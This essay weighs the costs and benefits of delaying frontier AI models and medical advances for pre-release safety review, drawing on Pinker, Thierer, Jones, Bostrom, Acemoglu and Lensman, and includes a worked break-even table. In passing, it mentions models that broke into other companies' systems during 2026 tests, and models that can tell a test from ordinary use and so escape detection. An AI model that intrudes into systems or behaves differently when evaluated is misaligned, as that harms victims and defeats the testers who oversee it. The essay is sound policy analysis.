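The psychologist Steven Pinker told bioethicists to "get out of the way" in *The moral imperative for bioethics*, a newspaper article he wrote in 2015 during a debate over limits on gene editing. He cites an estimate that people lost 2.5 billion years of life and health to early death and disability in 2010, about a third of what they could have had. The loss per person had fallen by 35 percent over the previous two decades, partly because of better drugs and surgery. If research does this much good, even a one-year delay to an effective treatment could mean death or disability for millions of people. Whitney and Schneider use the same reasoning in their estimate for a single study, the heart-attack trial.

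Pinker also doubts that a pause makes anyone safer. He thinks nobody can predict technology more than a few years ahead, so policies based on distant harms will probably do more damage than good. Critics once condemned vaccination, organ transplants and in-vitro fertilisation, all of which are now ordinary medicine. He makes an exception for identifiable harm to patients and research subjects, but thinks they already have ample protection.

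In *Pinker on the Moral Imperative for Bioethics*, Holly Fernandez Lynch (2015) called Pinker's advice overbroad but did not take it as a demand to abolish review boards. She liked the idea of changing the default, so that society welcomes a scientific advance unless it has a strong reason to worry. In *The Moral Imperative for Bioethics*, Daniel Sokol, a lawyer who has sat on several ethics committees, found Pinker's suggestion surprising but was sure that many scientists would share his view.

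Adam Thierer wants the same default for technology in general. In the Mercatus Center's *Permissionless Innovation*, he argues that if officials always plan for the worst case, the best case will never happen. In his view, the public then gets fewer services, higher prices and slower growth, and society loses the chance to learn from trying things. In the Technology Liberation Front's *Permissionless Innovation* (2016), a blog post about the book, he grants that many worries about safety, security and privacy are valid, but objects to using them as grounds for regulating in advance. He would rather policymakers support general institutions such as courts, contracts and property rights.

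Courts can discourage innovation too. The economist Joshua Gans (2024) cites a study in which patenting of medical implants fell by 35 percent once it seemed that product liability might be extended. A company unsure what it may be liable for later may hesitate as much as one waiting for permission.

The Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) argues against delaying frontier models. The think tank accepts that some security risks are real but prefers the collaborative testing that CAISI does at its best. It warns that even an arrangement short of formal licensing leaves developers unsure how much influence the government has over a release.

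### The case for delay

Pinker's argument depends on his view that biomedical progress will always be incremental, so people can deal with foreseeable harms as they arise. This is a fair description of most drugs, which a regulator can withdraw. It is much less convincing for an AI model that thousands of strangers have copied, or one that has already helped somebody spread a disease. A company can end an unnecessary delay when it learns that the product is safe, but it may have no way to undo a release.

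Another argument for delay is that it can protect people who never agreed to the risk. A customer who buys an AI program accepts some of its dangers in return for its benefits, but a patient whose hospital loses its records to a hacker using the same program made no such choice and may not know the program exists. Before the release, reviewers can consider the interests of patients who have no chance to do so themselves.

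People who die waiting for a cure did not consent to the delay either, so the lack of consent can't settle the question alone. But many people think it is worse to cause a stranger's death than to fail to prevent one, and they will favour delay when delaying and proceeding are expected to lead to about the same number of deaths.

In June 2026, Amodei argued for mandatory tests on the grounds that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had already shown that AI poses real risks to cybersecurity, and that biological risks may soon follow. He wants the government to be able to block or reverse a release. If he is right about the evidence, Pinker's objection to speculative harms does not apply to these risks.

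In the same essay, Amodei argues almost the opposite about medicine. A new drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through regulation, and he fears that regulators will hold up treatments designed with AI because regulators expect most drug candidates to fail. He wants them to prepare to accept computer simulations in place of some experiments once the simulations work. Wanting stricter review of models and faster review of medicines is consistent if models carry more of the irreversible risk, but delaying a model that could design medicines also delays those medicines.

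### Learning by waiting

Economists have tried to work out how much caution such arguments justify. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy in which every industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may have a disastrous flaw. If it does, the disaster comes at an unpredictable time, the damage is proportional to the technology's power, and some industries cannot switch back.

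Every year without a disaster makes it less likely that the flaw exists. In the paper's numerical example, society initially believes there is a 20 percent chance of a flaw, which would take an average of 20 years to cause a disaster. By Bayes' rule, that probability falls to about 13 percent after ten years without a disaster and 8 percent after twenty. The best policy is therefore to let the least dangerous industries adopt the technology first and the others follow, slowly in the beginning and then faster.

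The example assumes that damage in each industry would be one to five times its output and that half the industries using the technology would be unable to stop using it. If the new technology grows by 2.6 percent a year, compared with 2 percent for the old one, full adoption should take about 40 years. If it grows by 3.8 percent, adoption should take almost 60. Faster growth justifies slower adoption because a technology that improves faster also becomes dangerous faster. It also makes the distant future more valuable relative to the present, so a few years' wait matters less. In industries where the damage would be smaller than the benefit, faster growth is instead a reason to adopt sooner.

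In this model, private companies adopt the technology too early because they pay for only part of the damage. A regulator could correct this with a tax that reflects the danger in each industry. If it cannot set a separate tax for each industry, it could keep the technology out of the most dangerous ones until the risk has fallen and allow it in the rest. The model therefore supports selective review better than a rule that delays adoption in every industry.

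The crucial assumption is that society learns about the danger at the same speed however few industries use the technology. If people learn mainly by using it, they will learn little during a long wait. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge this and suggest that it might justify experiments in a few industries. People probably learn about AI's dangers partly by using it and partly beforehand. The models that broke into other companies' systems in 2026 did so during tests, so developers can discover some dangers before release, but tests cannot show everything that millions of customers will do.

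### How much risk growth is worth

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) asks how great a risk of human extinction would be worth taking for faster growth. In his simplest model, AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year, but each year of using it brings a 1 percent chance that everyone dies. In this model, society should keep using AI as long as the extra growth is worth more than the lives at risk.

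Jones values a year of an average American's life at about $250,000, or roughly six times that person's annual consumption. Since 10 percent growth is ten times the 1 percent risk, the gamble is worth taking until a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption. The question is how much richer people must become before they value their lives that highly.

The answer depends on how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks as people get richer. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being (log utility), a year of life is worth 6 + ln *c* years of consumption, where *c* is future consumption as a multiple of today's. That value reaches ten when *c* is e⁴, or about 55. Reaching that level takes 40 years, with a 33 percent chance of extinction along the way.

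Another common assumption is that money cannot raise well-being above a certain level. In Jones's central case, a year of life is then worth 7*c* − 1 years of consumption. This value reaches ten years when *c* is only 1.57. Society should stop using the AI after four and a half years, after taking a total risk of about 4 percent. If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, society should not start at all under either assumption.

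In a second model, Jones considers a single gamble at the moment society adopts AI. With the same ceiling on well-being, growth of 10 percent a year justifies a risk of up to 4.9 percent, and even infinite wealth justifies only 7.1 percent. But if the AI also halves the death rate, so that people live 200 years instead of 100, the acceptable risk at 10 percent growth rises to 29 percent, because longer life does not lose its value the way extra money does. When the danger is extinction, Pinker's argument about disease is therefore much stronger than Thierer's argument about prices and services.

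Jones does not consider that waiting might make AI safer. In *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, Houlden (2024) extended Jones's work to include pauses, and in August 2025 reported an error in the code behind those results. The corrected version shows that a pause is best in some cases. The correction also shows that a precise answer from such a model can depend on a programming mistake as well as an assumption.

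Jones (2025) also estimates how much society should spend to reduce the danger, in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* If preventing a death is worth $10 million, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. He finds that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year would be justified in most of the scenarios he tried, even if future generations counted for nothing. The salaries of a few hundred reviewers would be trivial by comparison, so the drawback worth debating is the delay.

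### Surgery for a dying patient

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares launching superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligence could cure disease and reverse ageing. If everybody had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, people would live about 1,400 more years on average, instead of the 40 he assumes they have left now. An immediate launch would then lengthen the average life if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where *x* is the chance that AI kills everyone. This holds for any risk below 97 percent.

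That result depends mostly on the assumed 1,400 years. If superintelligence raised people's remaining life expectancy from 40 years to only 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 percent.

Bostrom then asks how long to wait if safety research reduces the risk over time. In his model, about 2.5 percent of people die in each year of waiting, so waiting makes sense only while research reduces the risk by roughly 2.5 percentage points a year. Suppose research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. If the risk starts at 50 percent, the first year removes about five percentage points, and the best wait is more than nine years. If it starts at 20 percent, the first year removes about two points, and the best wait is eight months. If it starts at 5 percent, launching immediately is better.

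A more detailed version assumes that safety research goes fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. In that case, the best plan is often to develop the system quickly, then pause for some months before releasing it widely. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Pre-deployment testers do their work in a similar pause, though they usually get weeks rather than months.

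In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom also models safety tests whose results can change the launch date. The tests improved the expected outcome in all eight scenarios. In one, they lengthened the average wait from 1.5 to 3 years and reduced the risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 percent. In another, they shortened the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years, because a run of good results could end it early, but slightly raised the risk. Review can therefore save time if the alternative is a fixed pause. Bostrom stresses that the value of tests depends on whether the people in charge let the results affect the launch.

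All these results count only people who are alive now. Replying to criticism of the LessWrong version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom called this moral view one element that a more plausible one might include. In 2003 he showed that very long delays can be best if future generations count and the delay makes extinction less likely. Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the accelerationism he finds in recent papers by Bostrom and Amodei "abhorrent", although Amodei wants compulsory tests.

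The comparison with surgery has another weakness. A patient consents to an operation on his own body, but launching a superintelligence affects everyone, and no single person can weigh the risks and consent for them all. Bostrom recognises that people's interests differ, since the old and the sick have more reason to want an early launch than the young and healthy.

He also lists ways in which a pause could backfire. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause when it matters. Work may move to the military or to less careful countries, and better computer chips may make progress more sudden when the pause ends. These objections apply more to a long halt than to a month's review, but compliance work could displace real safety work under a review of any length.

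### A break-even calculation

A reviewer judging one product needs a simpler calculation. For example, if a hypothetical product is worth $10 billion a year to society, a review that delays it by 30 days costs $10 billion × 30/365, or about $0.82 billion. If the product might cause $100 billion of harm, the review has to reduce the probability of that harm by more than 0.82 percentage points to be worthwhile.

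The reduction is the product of three probabilities:

reduction = chance of harm × chance that reviewers detect the danger × chance that the developer then prevents it

If the chance of harm is 5 percent, reviewers have a 50 percent chance of finding the danger, and the developer has a 50 percent chance of acting on what they find, the review reduces the chance of harm by 1.25 percentage points. That prevents $1.25 billion of expected harm, so the review is worth doing. If the developer acts on only 20 percent of the dangers reviewers find, the reduction is 0.5 points, and the review costs more than the expected harm it prevents. The review breaks even when the developer acts on about a third of the dangers found.

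A reviewer's power therefore matters as much as skill, because society waits the same 30 days whether or not the company has to act on the findings. The chance of detecting a fault matters just as much, and reviewers may overestimate it if the fault is rare or the model can distinguish a test from ordinary use.

The table changes one assumption at a time. All amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Change to the example | Cost of the review | Expected harm prevented | Worthwhile? |
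|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 | 1.25 | Yes |
| Developer acts on 20 percent of warnings | 0.82 | 0.50 | No |
| Reviewers wrongly block 10 percent of safe products for six more months | 1.30 | 1.25 | No |
| One review in 100 makes a developer abandon a good product | 1.28 | 1.25 | No |
| Users get the full benefit, only 30 days later | 0.15 | 1.25 | Yes |
| Chance of harm is 0.5 percent | 0.82 | 0.13 | No |
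| Reviewers do 20 of the 30 days' work before the product is ready | 0.27 | 1.25 | Yes |

Wrongly blocking safe products can easily cancel the benefit of review, because most products are safe and reviewers have many more chances to block a safe one than a dangerous one. In this example, six months without the product costs $5 billion, and review stops being worthwhile once reviewers wrongly block more than about 9 percent of safe products. Trying harder to catch every dangerous product may make things worse if it also leads reviewers to block many safe ones.

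The cost of a delay also depends on whether it postpones a benefit or destroys it. The basic calculation treats the month of lost benefit as gone for good, which is right if a better product will replace this one on a fixed date. But if customers will use the product for five years whenever it comes out, they lose only the advantage of having it sooner. At a discount rate of 4 percent a year, that loss is about $0.15 billion, and the review is worthwhile even if the developer acts on only 20 percent of warnings.

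Some losses are permanent, however, because a patient who dies during the 30 days can't benefit from a treatment that arrives on day 31. At Jones's $10 million a life, a product worth $10 billion a year could be a treatment that saves 1,000 people a year, and about 82 of them would die because of a 30-day delay. The loss is also permanent if a product never appears, which is Thierer's worry. Losing five years of a good product costs about $45 billion after discounting, so a 1 percent chance of that is enough to make the review's expected costs exceed its benefits.

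### Harms without a price

There is no agreed dollar value for a rigged election or the loss of privacy, but reviewers can still use the calculation to find how much a harm must be worth to justify a delay. A delay that costs $0.82 billion and reduces the probability of harm by 1.25 percentage points is worthwhile if avoiding the harm is worth more than about $66 billion. People who cannot agree on the value of a fair election may still agree that it is worth more than that. If the harm is loss of life, the threshold is about 6,600 deaths, valuing each life at $10 million.

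Very large harms create the opposite problem, because even a tiny reduction in their probability seems to justify any delay. If a review lowered every American's risk of death by one in a million, Jones's figure would make it worth $10 a person, or about $3.4 billion for 340 million people. That is four times the cost of the delay, but no tester could measure so small a change, so supporters of the review can assert it and opponents can deny it without evidence. In such cases reviewers should explain how the product could cause the disaster and what they would do to prevent it, rather than rely on the number alone.

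Uncertainty about the size of the harm is still a reason for some caution. Acemoglu and Lensman find that any chance of large, irreversible damage makes the best delay longer, even if the expected damage is small.

### Reviewing the riskiest products

The same review can be worthwhile for a dangerous product and wasteful for a safe one. Suppose there are 100 products, each worth $10 billion a year. Ten have a 5 percent chance of causing $100 billion of harm, and the other 90 have a 0.1 percent chance of causing the same harm. Giving all of them the 30-day review would cost about $82 billion and prevent less than $15 billion of expected harm. Reviewing only the ten risky ones would cost $8.2 billion and prevent $12.5 billion.

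Identifying those ten requires a preliminary check of every product. If the check delays each product by one day, it costs another $2.7 billion and leaves a gain of about $1.5 billion. A ten-day check would cost $27 billion, far more than the review would otherwise gain. The screening therefore has to be quick or take place while the developer is still building the product. A simple rule about what the product can do or where customers will use it may work better than a careful judgment of each case.

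A deadline can limit the delay caused by a full review, but only a reviewer with enough staff can meet it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed framework on this point. Under the framework, CAISI would have to evaluate models before release but could not block them, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluation was late. In the example, if reviewers finished only half their work on time and the unfinished half achieved nothing, the average reduction would fall from 1.25 points to about 0.63, and the reviews would no longer be worthwhile. Hiring more testers would then do more good than extending the deadline, since an extension would also lengthen the delay.

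### Facts and values

Many of these disputes are about facts, even when the people involved describe them as matters of principle. Pinker and Amodei disagree partly because Pinker was writing about treatments that improve slowly and Amodei is writing about models that improve fast. Other factual questions are whether testers find dangers before release, how often developers act on warnings, and whether society learns more from waiting or from use. Reviewers could answer some of these by planting faults for testers to find and keeping records. They may only be able to guess at others, such as how likely a superintelligence is to kill everyone, until it is too late to use the answer.

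Better evidence would not settle whether future generations should count. Someone who counts only people alive today can accept a high risk of extinction for the sake of longer lives, while someone who counts everyone who might ever live may accept almost none. Evidence also would not settle whether a 10 percent chance of extinction is worse than the certain death of a tenth of humanity. Jones treats them as equal because each person's risk is the same, but he notes that many people would disagree. The case for a delay also depends on how to weigh harm to strangers against benefits to customers. If harm to people who never accepted the risk counts double, the 30-day review needs to reduce the probability of harm by only 0.41 percentage points to justify the delay.

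Some questions involve both facts and value judgments. Economists can observe how much money people want for doing a dangerous job, which is evidence about the value of a life and about how quickly extra money loses its appeal. But a government need not apply the same attitudes to the survival of humanity. Society also has to choose whether to allow a product until somebody shows that it is dangerous, or hold it back until its maker shows that it is safe. That choice depends on how often each rule goes wrong and on which mistake is worse.

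Reviewers are qualified to estimate how often a model helps with a cyberattack, but they have no special authority to decide how much people not yet born should matter. A legislature could set the discount rate and the value of a life that reviewers must use, as governments already do when they decide which roads to make safer.
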